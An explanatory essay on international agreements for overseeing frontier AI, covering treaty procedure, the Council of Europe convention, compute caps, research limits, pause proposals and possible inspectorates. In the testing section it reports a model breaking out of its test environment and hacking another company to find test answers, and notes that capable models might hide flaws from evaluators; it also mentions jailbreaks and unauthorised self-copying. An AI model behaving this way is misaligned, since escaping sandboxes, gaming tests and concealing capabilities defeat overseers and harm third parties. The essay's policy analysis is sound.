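# Designing international agreements for oversight of advanced AI systems

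## What an international agreement is, and which ones already cover AI

An international agreement on advanced AI is a set of promises between governments about how they, and the companies on their territory, will develop, test or use the most capable AI systems. Governments have made many promises about AI since 2019, nearly all in texts that are not legally binding. The only treaty devoted to AI is a human rights convention that opened for signature in September 2024 and had not entered into force by late 2026. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

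### How states make a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets out the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A 1986 convention also covers agreements with international organisations, which matters for AI because the European Union signs treaties in its own name.

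Negotiation ends with adoption, the formal act that fixes the treaty's wording. At a conference called to write a treaty, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses a different rule, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. States then sign the treaty. After that, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a parliament, a head of state or both decide under the national constitution whether to ratify, and the government then hands over a signed instrument of ratification. For most treaties, this last step binds the state and makes it a party. The treaty enters into force once the number of states set in its final clauses have ratified it. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines entry into force as the moment when a treaty becomes legally binding.

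A state that signs a treaty must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Kritsiotis quotes the underlying rule in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty’s Object and Purpose*. Under that rule, the duty lasts until the state makes clear that it will not join. If a treaty capped the size of AI systems, a signatory that rushed to build one enormous system before the cap took effect might well breach this duty, though it would surely dispute that.

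Joining a treaty takes time. The EU favoured the AI convention from the start, but it took twenty months to go from signing it in September 2024 to ratifying it in May 2026. dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial* reports that the European Parliament approved it in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. AI companies released several generations of models between the signing and ratification.

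A political declaration, a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty, skips most of these steps, and ministers can agree on one at a two-day summit. Whether a text is a treaty depends on whether the governments meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example of a text that states merely aspire to follow, while the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. A government that ignores a political declaration faces embarrassment, but one that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and the other parties can demand that it stop and make amends. This difference is real but limited, because no world police force enforces either kind of promise.

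A framework convention falls between a vague declaration and a detailed treaty. States first agree on general aims and a place to meet, and leave specific duties to later treaties called protocols. The usual example is the 1985 Vienna Convention, which set the general objective of protecting the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added substantive obligations on the chemicals that damage it. A state must normally consent to each protocol separately, so some states can accept more duties than others. This approach is appealing for AI because nobody in 2026 can write technical limits that are sure to make sense in 2030. The danger is that states never agree on the protocols and so have a place to meet but no specific duties.

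Under the consensus rule, a decision fails if any participating state formally objects. A decent argument for the rule is that a treaty binds only the states that join, so outvoting a state does not commit it to anything. A text on advanced AI adopted over American or Chinese objections would leave out the laboratories it was meant to govern. But the rule also gives the most reluctant government a veto over every sentence, and negotiators who know this tend to drop contested clauses before anyone objects. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, have worked under this rule for years.

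### Frontier AI, compute and FLOP

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. Developers train such a model by using chips to process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Compute means the computing work needed to train or run a model, or the chips that do that work. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. If a company ran 10,000 chips at full speed for 100 days, and each chip performed a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second, the total would be about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Real chips idle part of the time, so a real training run of that size would take longer. People who design treaties like to use compute because chips are physical objects that are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and because a legal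 text can specify a number of FLOP, whereas the meaning of "dangerous capability" would be disputed. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As methods improve, developers can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a limit that made sense when a treaty was signed becomes outdated.

### Why states might want an agreement, and why they struggle to get one

The most obvious reason to want an international agreement on AI is that the harms cross borders. A criminal on another continent can use a model to help break into a hospital's computers, so a government that regulates its own laboratories strictly is still exposed to models built elsewhere. Another reason is that some countries depend on others for access to advanced models. In June 2026, the US government cut off all foreign nations from the most powerful models of the American company Anthropic for two weeks. Hürriyet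 Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) linked the cutoff to European worries about relying on the United States. A state without frontier laboratories might accept considerable international regulation in exchange for reliable access.

Governments with such laboratories worry instead about losing a race. Some people expect that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would gain a military and economic lead that nobody else could close. Even a modest chance of this is enough to worry a defence ministry and give it a reason to act.

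States can become less secure by trying to protect themselves, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Suppose states A and B each have one leading AI laboratory. A trains a large model to find holes in the software of its own power grid, but the same model can find holes in B's grid. Officials in B cannot see inside A's laboratory and would be reckless to assume that its aim is defensive, so B trains a larger model. Officials in A, who already suspected B, take its new data centre as proof that they were right. Neither government wanted a fight, but both are now less secure and have less time for safety testing.

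If the two leaders met and each truthfully said they would stop if the other did, the promises alone would change little. Both would be better off if both stopped, but each would have to consider that the other might carry on in secret, and that they might find out too late to catch up. The promises would help much more if each side could check whether the other was keeping its word, early enough to respond.

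The story assumes that each government mainly fears the other one. If the leaders of A came to believe that neither laboratory could control what it was building, they would see no benefit in getting there first and would have a reason to slow down regardless of what B did. The prospects of an agreement probably depend more on how many people in power believe this, and how strongly, than on any detail of drafting.

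### The Council of Europe convention

The only AI treaty governments have written so far covers a less contentious part of the subject. It is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, negotiated by the 46 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, also took part in the negotiations, but China did not. The Council of Europe describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

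Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of a framework convention to a 2020 feasibility study, which gave three arguments for it: detailed duties might be premature, states would accept looser ones more readily, and rigid rules might hinder innovation.

Most duties in the Council of Europe convention (2024) are loose. They require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some end, such as keeping AI consistent with human rights, protecting elections and the independence of judges, or securing transparency, privacy and equal treatment. The provisions on remedies are more concrete. Where a system can significantly affect someone's human rights, the party must take measures so that the person can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority. Parties must also have measures to identify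 and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with testing before first use where appropriate. The convention itself bans no uses of AI, but Article 16 requires each party to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

The word "maintain" matters because it allows a party to rely on laws it already has, as the drafters accept in the explanatory report issued alongside the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). They also disclaim any intention to create new human rights. Stoyanova argues that more abstract obligations need not be weaker, because the convention ties them to human rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties when it interprets its own. This is a fair point about how judges can extend such a text, but it helps more with discrimination by a welfare agency's software than with the dangers of a frontier training run.

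Public authorities and companies acting on their behalf must comply in full. The state must "address" the risks from all other companies, but may choose how. Stoyanova shows that the drafts from 2022 and early 2023 applied directly to private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to human review. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct regulation of companies and most of those rights. The final version only requires parties to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Civil society groups blamed the United States for weakening the text, but the negotiating positions remain confidential, so the influence of any single state is hard to document.

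Each party must declare which approach it will take to private companies. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, includes three declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do so through its 2024 AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", which the drafters' commentary says can be voluntary. A government could therefore reasonably argue that the convention allows it to ratify and still leave its AI laboratories to regulate themselves.

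The exceptions matter even more for frontier AI:

- **National defence** lies outside the convention altogether.
- **National security:** a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, though these must still respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions.
- **Research and development:** the convention does not cover work on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

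The security exception drew criticism first. SecurityWeek observed that in periods of high tension, a country can define almost anything as a matter of national security. The drafters tried to limit the exception. According to their commentary, the convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, as well as ordinary police work where national security is not at stake. But the convention has no court of its own to enforce these limits, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

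For anyone worried about frontier development, the research exception is probably the bigger gap. A laboratory can train the world's most powerful model, and most of the convention will not apply as long as the model is not available for use and the testing stays harmless. According to the Council of Europe commentary, a model should in principle comply once it is released, "including in regard to [its] design and development", so the exemption partly just delays compliance. The wording does not make clear whether a model that a company uses only in-house counts as available. During research, little applies beyond a provision that parties should exchange information about significant risks, including risks that arise in research.

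Representatives of the parties follow up on the agreement at a Conference of the Parties, where they discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and consider additions to it. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each must also set up or designate an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The agreement provides for no international inspectors or penalties. Every party must explicitly accept an amendment, which is stricter than consensus, where it is enough that no party objects.

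Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026); the count includes the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch government database still showed no others in late October. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if the remaining requirements were met in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. The Council of Europe already lists the EU as a party, which is correct in the sense that the EU has consented to the treaty. Under the stricter definition in the United Nations convention, a party is a state for which the treaty is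 in force, so there are no parties yet.

Because China took no part in drafting the treaty, it can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if it is invited with the unanimous consent of the parties.

### The other instruments

Besides this one treaty, there are several international texts on AI that have no legal force. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted its AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In autumn 2023, the G7 governments issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process, and countries at a British summit agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, which specifically addressed frontier AI. A UN scientific panel on AI and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026 are more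 recent. The EU's AI Act is legally binding, but it is the law of one bloc, and other states have made no commitments under it.

| Instrument or forum | Binding? | Does it touch frontier development? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes for parties, once in force | Barely; most research before release is exempt |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, as EU law | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market |
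| OECD AI principles (2019) | No | Only through general principles |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | No | Only through general principles |
| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | No | Yes, as voluntary guidance to developers |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | Yes, but it sets no limits |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | It assesses evidence and makes no rules |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (2026) | No | Yes |
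| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty so far | No, weapons only |

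## What states could promise each other about AI development

The texts governments have agreed on so far mostly let each state choose its own measures. Researchers and campaigners have proposed six kinds of firmer promise: sharing information, testing models before release, banning particular uses or behaviours, capping the compute used for training, limiting research, and temporarily pausing development. These are listed roughly from least to most demanding for governments, though a thorough duty to share information could be more demanding than a high compute cap.

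Two proposals are detailed enough to show how such promises would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, sets out article by article a full draft agreement that would stop AI development well short of superintelligence. It appeared in a conference's proceedings in July 2026. That same month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China slow down together. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

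### Sharing information and testing models

At a minimum, states could promise to inform each other about AI development, for instance when a laboratory plans a very large training run or a model behaves dangerously in a test. This would mainly ease the security dilemma, because each government would have less to guess about. But a duty to report does not stop anyone from building anything, and a state could leave a secret project out of its reports.

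Plan A takes the idea much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained the plan in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including the models' architecture, the training methods and the techniques meant to make them behave. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo expects this to speed up safety research, expose careless companies and show the public what values developers are putting into their models. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues in its subtitle that we "could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

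People who agree that AI should slow down disagree about sharing information, because publishing a method gives it to everyone. Kokotajlo counts this as a benefit, since he wants companies in many countries to catch up so that nobody has a monopoly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal broke down after China had caught up, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to publish the most dangerous research.

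A common testing rule would require each state to make its developers run agreed tests on a model before release and withhold it if it failed. The rule would mainly guard against misuse. If a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, testers have a decent chance of finding out before the public does. The tests are less useful against a model that works against its own developers because, as Kokotajlo points out, a capable, situationally aware model might hide its flaws until it no longer needs to.

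A rule about release also takes effect too late, because by the time anyone tests a finished model, thieves can steal it and its developer can use it in-house. Kokotajlo's interview also covers a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. A rule about release would not have prevented this, because the harm occurred during testing.

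### Red lines

A red line is an absolute ban on a particular AI behaviour or use of AI. On 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement and an independent organisation to put them into practice. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

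The call lets governments choose the lines but suggests some candidates. Some would ban uses, such as mass surveillance, social scoring, or giving AI a role in nuclear warfare. Others would ban behaviours, meaning things a model must not do even when a user asks, such as copying itself without permission or designing a biological weapon.

To ban a use of AI, a state has to outlaw it, prosecute offenders and obey the ban itself. Obeying it is the hard part, because governments are the main customers for mass surveillance. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A government that objects to those limits in a contract is unlikely to accept them in a treaty. Days after the call came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United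 States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

Bans on model behaviours are technically difficult because no developer can guarantee how a model will behave. Scher and colleagues note that frontier models in 2025 were still easy to jailbreak, so users could get round their refusals by wording a request cleverly. Read strictly, a ban on models that help design biological weapons would outlaw any model with enough knowledge of biology. If the treaty only asked for reasonable precautions, each government would decide for itself what was reasonable, and the red line would be less clear.

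Red lines work best where no state badly wants to cross them. The United States and China have already agreed that AI should not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, probably because neither country's generals wanted to hand over that decision. Red lines do much less to prevent superintelligence, because a laboratory could respect all of them and still train a far more capable model each year.

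### Caps on training compute

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the size of the training run. Each state would have to ban oversized runs by anyone on its territory, itself included, under these rules:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
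| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

Existing models have a lower limit because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall the released models, but it can forbid large upgrades to them. Lower-precision operations count in full, so developers cannot evade the limits by switching to lower precision.

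A developer planning a monitored run would have to report it in advance, hand over the training code, open its data to supervised inspection and use only techniques on an approved list. The run could start once American and Chinese inspectors at the site had agreed in writing. Officials could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also exempt work they judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

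The cap applies to the total number of operations, regardless of how many chips a company uses or how long it runs them. For example, a company might have 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, the chip that the draft uses as its unit. Together the chips would do 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the cap of 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company with 100 such chips would reach it in about 290 days.

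These are not huge companies. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier FLOP example would reach the limit in about 28 hours at full speed.

The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues argue that this would make an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware infeasibly slow. Their argument holds for training a new model, because 16 chips at the speed assumed here would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but it is weaker for the limit on further training of existing models. The same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months, so a patient group could download a strong model and give it a forbidden amount of extra training on unmonitored hardware.

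Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. Suppose that states sign the treaty when a certain dangerous model takes exactly 10^24 FLOP to train, and that the trend continues:

| Years after signing | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 100 chips | Time on 16 chips |
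|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 29 days | 290 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 96 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 32 days | 200 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1 day | 11 days | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 hours | 4 days | 22 days |

Early in the fifth year, the run needs less than 10^22 FLOP, so the treaty allows the developer to train the model it was meant to prevent without telling anyone. States could keep up by cutting the cap by two thirds every year, but they would then be regulating smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer machines would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor those machines and think it would be wrong to try.

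Scher and colleagues set the draft's 10^24 limit slightly below the size of leading models in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24, partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three a year, they would be about four times as efficient sixteen months later, in December 2026. A 10^24 run could then produce a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which would eliminate the buffer. States that wanted the protection the draft offered in 2025 would have to start from a lower limit.

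A training cap also doesn't cover the operations a model performs after training. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have made models more capable partly by letting them compute for longer before they answer.

### Limits on research

States could promise to stop looking for better algorithms, since these can erode a compute cap. Scher and colleagues describe restricting research as normally a bad idea and say they take no pleasure in proposing it, but they think a cap would fail without it. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady improvement. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. Someone might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

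Their draft restricts research only if it would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It gives four examples:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread a training run over many sites to escape monitoring
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

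An international office would classify restricted research as either "controlled" or "banned". States would monitor controlled research and let the office review it. They would have to stop anyone from conducting, funding, teaching, hosting or publishing banned research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

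That last condition would be hard to apply. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to train a model of proteins may have found a cheaper way to train a chatbot without knowing it. The draft proposes an office to rule on unclear cases, much as US officials decide what counts as a nuclear secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

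Enforcement would also be harder than for training runs, which need buildings full of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and they think governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But they also estimate that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative approach unnoticed.

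The draft concentrates on preventing new models because, as of August 2025, existing ones did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the path to superintelligence. By July 2026, Kokotajlo was complaining that AI companies were automating their own jobs before everyone else's. If existing models can do the banned research, inspectors have to know what the chips are being used for even when nobody is training a model, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder to check.

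### What the MIRI draft would cost

Together, the cap and the research limits amount to a halt, which Scher and colleagues think might have to last for decades. They concede that this would have several drawbacks. The world would lose some of the benefits of more capable AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose secrets. The United States would give up its technological lead. Governments would also gain powers they could abuse, since the plan calls for gathering AI chips into monitored sites and tracking researchers.

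The lost benefits are probably smaller than they sound, because people could keep using existing models. Kokotajlo, whose own plan is less strict, thinks that even if AI progress stopped completely, businesses would spend the next twenty years learning to use what already exists, with an effect comparable to the internet's. Medicine might lose more because, although the draft protects specialised medical research, it would stop anyone from building the more capable general-purpose model that might have found a cure.

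How much the United States would give up depends on how one measures its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the country paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An American official might reply that the United States also has far more chips than China, an advantage that could last for years, and that the agreement would stop it from using most of them for frontier training.

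Scher and colleagues respond to the concern about authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but it fails for anyone who doesn't, because the surveillance would be certain and the danger speculative. They also admit that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign such an agreement.

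People easily confuse the MIRI agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues, with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two share much of their wording, the same FLOP limits and the 16-chip rule. They differ mostly in who makes decisions. The book's treaty gives every party a vote and creates a 15-seat council, while the MIRI agreement puts the United States and China in charge. The book's treaty also treats a monitored run as approved if officials don't respond within 30 days, a deadline they can extend, whereas the MIRI agreement requires the developer to keep waiting for a response. Scher and colleagues set out stages that begin with transparency measures, but the notes to the book's treaty advise governments against taking smaller steps first.

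### Plan A and the length of a pause

A pause is a promise to stop for a while and then resume. It gives people time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, without which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. From then on, they ban the runaway process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan, describes a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise together at the same rate. They stop raising it around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. They then use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, and resume progress towards superintelligence in 2040.

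The plan strictly limits capabilities but lets companies build far more chips and run many more copies of their models. In the story, the economy grows so fast that governments agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the pause could continue indefinitely past 2040 if researchers had not solved alignment.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to plan for a much longer wait:

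- **Treaties break down.** The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026.
- **Some chips would stay hidden.** The plan assumes that inspectors find 98.5% of them. A secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but it might get there in the end.
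- **Technology moves on.** Once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model, no state can be sure that others are keeping the deal.
- **AI is not the only danger.** Every year without advanced AI is another year in which people face nuclear war and engineered pandemics without its help.

The table of falling FLOP requirements illustrates the same problem as the point about technology, and the two plans draw opposite conclusions from it. Scher and colleagues want to ban the research so that the halt can last. The AI Futures Project expects any deal to weaken with time and wants to benefit from it before that happens.

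Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, thinks the growth in chips could make the deal's collapse more dangerous than having no deal. It reads the plan as allowing the world's compute to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a runaway process about five times faster. At that rate, a process that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. Companies would also know of powerful algorithms that the deal had stopped them from using, and a cheat could start using them at once. Plan A's proposed safeguard is that each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed.

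Forethought leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which states freeze the number of chips and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. A government that started this way could add chips later, whereas reversing a chip buildup would mean destroying extremely valuable property. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and capabilities gained through software may also be less safe, because developers might turn to models whose reasoning people cannot read. Forethought is unsure which approach is better, but its argument for keeping options open is a good one and applies to almost any pause.

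*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a different objection from Nate Soares of MIRI, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares expects humans and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. He would prefer a complete shutdown, though he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to bring one about. The AI Futures Project considered a shutdown and rejected it as unstable and hard to win support for. Much of this disagreement depends on whether one trusts treaties or alignment research less.

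Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. As thezvi says, anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

Plan A's central promise is also unfinished. Two governments that agree to raise a ceiling together still have to decide when, by how much, and what happens if one of them thinks the latest models are unsafe. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how each country would watch and threaten the other's chips, but contains no procedures for making decisions.

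## Which bodies could run an agreement

Plan A lacks decision procedures, which would be a problem in any agreement on AI because the technology changes faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty. Somebody has to decide when a compute cap is out of date, whether to inspect a suspicious data centre, and what to do if a model proves more dangerous than its developer expected. Governments have given comparable decisions to international bodies before, with mixed results.

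An agreement would create about six jobs:

| Job | Form that suits it | Closest thing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Scientific panel | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Set standards | Technical body with wide membership | Existing standards organisations and national AI safety institutes |
| Verify compliance | Inspectorate | Nothing |
| Convene states in an emergency | Small council, or a direct line between two powers | UN Security Council; a new US-China incident line |
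| Settle disputes | Council or tribunal | Nothing specific to AI |
| Share benefits | Joint laboratory, or an agency with an aid budget | A Chinese-led organisation, so far mostly on paper |

One institution would struggle to do all of this well. A scientific panel is more credible if it is open and has members from around the world, whereas an emergency council has to be small enough to meet within hours and discreet enough to be told about unpatched security flaws. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, favours a network of many bodies over a central one, mainly because AI develops so fast, and wants poorer countries to have more say in technical standards. A network seems fine for science and standards, but it is riskier for verification, because two agencies with incomplete lists of data centres could each assume that the other had checked a site.

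### Scientific panels

The usual model for assessing the science is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Almost every government is a member, and governments fund the work through voluntary contributions. Volunteer scientists review published research, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The great strength of this procedure is that ministers cannot easily dismiss a sentence their own delegates accepted. But it also lets any oil exporter bargain over the wording, and it is slow. The last full cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023. At that pace, an AI panel that started work when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would finish in about 2030.

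The UN General Assembly settled the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts, not government delegates, and can publish short thematic briefs as well as an annual report. Their first brief came out on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Emirati state news agency WAM (2026) reported that it covered AI safety and the risks from loss of human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel.

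The panel needs those experts more than the IPCC needs oil companies. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but much of the best evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. Without a legal right to see that evidence, the panel depends on what the companies choose to show it. Even a well-informed panel can only advise governments, as the IPCC has done on emissions since 1990.

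The same General Assembly resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others that first took place in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks that neither the panel nor the dialogue can lead to binding rules, and wrote in August that the UN was not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. A month later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

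### Inspectorates

Politicians often mean something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when they talk about an international body for AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the comparison in September, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The IAEA has about 180 member states, each with one vote at the annual General Conference. A 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions between meetings. The outgoing board picks 13 members of the next board, chiefly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22. Most votes need only a simple majority, and no state has a veto. Members pay compulsory contributions based on the UN's scale, and some also give money voluntarily. Each state agrees its own inspection arrangements with the agency and can refuse particular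 inspectors. The agency requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential.

The International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. This help was part of the original bargain, since states without the technology had little reason to accept inspections without getting something in return. An AI agency could similarly offer access to models and computing to states that accept inspections.

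The IAEA's record shows how an inspectorate can fail. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The IAEA's board can report a country that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response.

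A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the IAEA mostly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them, while an AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries in the lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for most IAEA inspections, does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to open their arsenals to inspectors. A fair nuclear equivalent would be an agency founded in 1957 with the right to inspect American and Soviet weapons laboratories, which neither government would have accepted.

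Inspectors would also find it harder to protect secrets than they do at nuclear sites. Someone with access to a laboratory's training code might be able to copy it, whereas a visitor to an enrichment plant can't leave with the uranium. A few ideas from the code could be worth a great deal to a rival.

### A joint laboratory

States could instead build the technology together, on the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's 25 member states each have one vote on its governing council and contribute roughly in proportion to national income. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A CERN for AI would give poorer members a share in the benefits, and states that trained their most powerful models together would have less reason to race each other.

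CERN costs its members well over a billion Swiss francs a year, which is little by the standards of AI. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) puts the bonds issued by the giant cloud companies in 2026 at more than $350 billion by around late September. A joint laboratory on CERN's budget would soon fall behind and could at best specialise in safety research. To stay in front, it would need either far more money or a treaty that stopped companies from competing with it, which would give one laboratory a monopoly on the most powerful AI systems.

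CERN's openness would also be a problem. Publishing details of a particle collision is harmless, but publishing a frontier model would give it to everyone, including people who want help with a weapon. If the laboratory kept its models secret, members would have to agree on who could use them. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for the more basic reason that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, whoever builds it.

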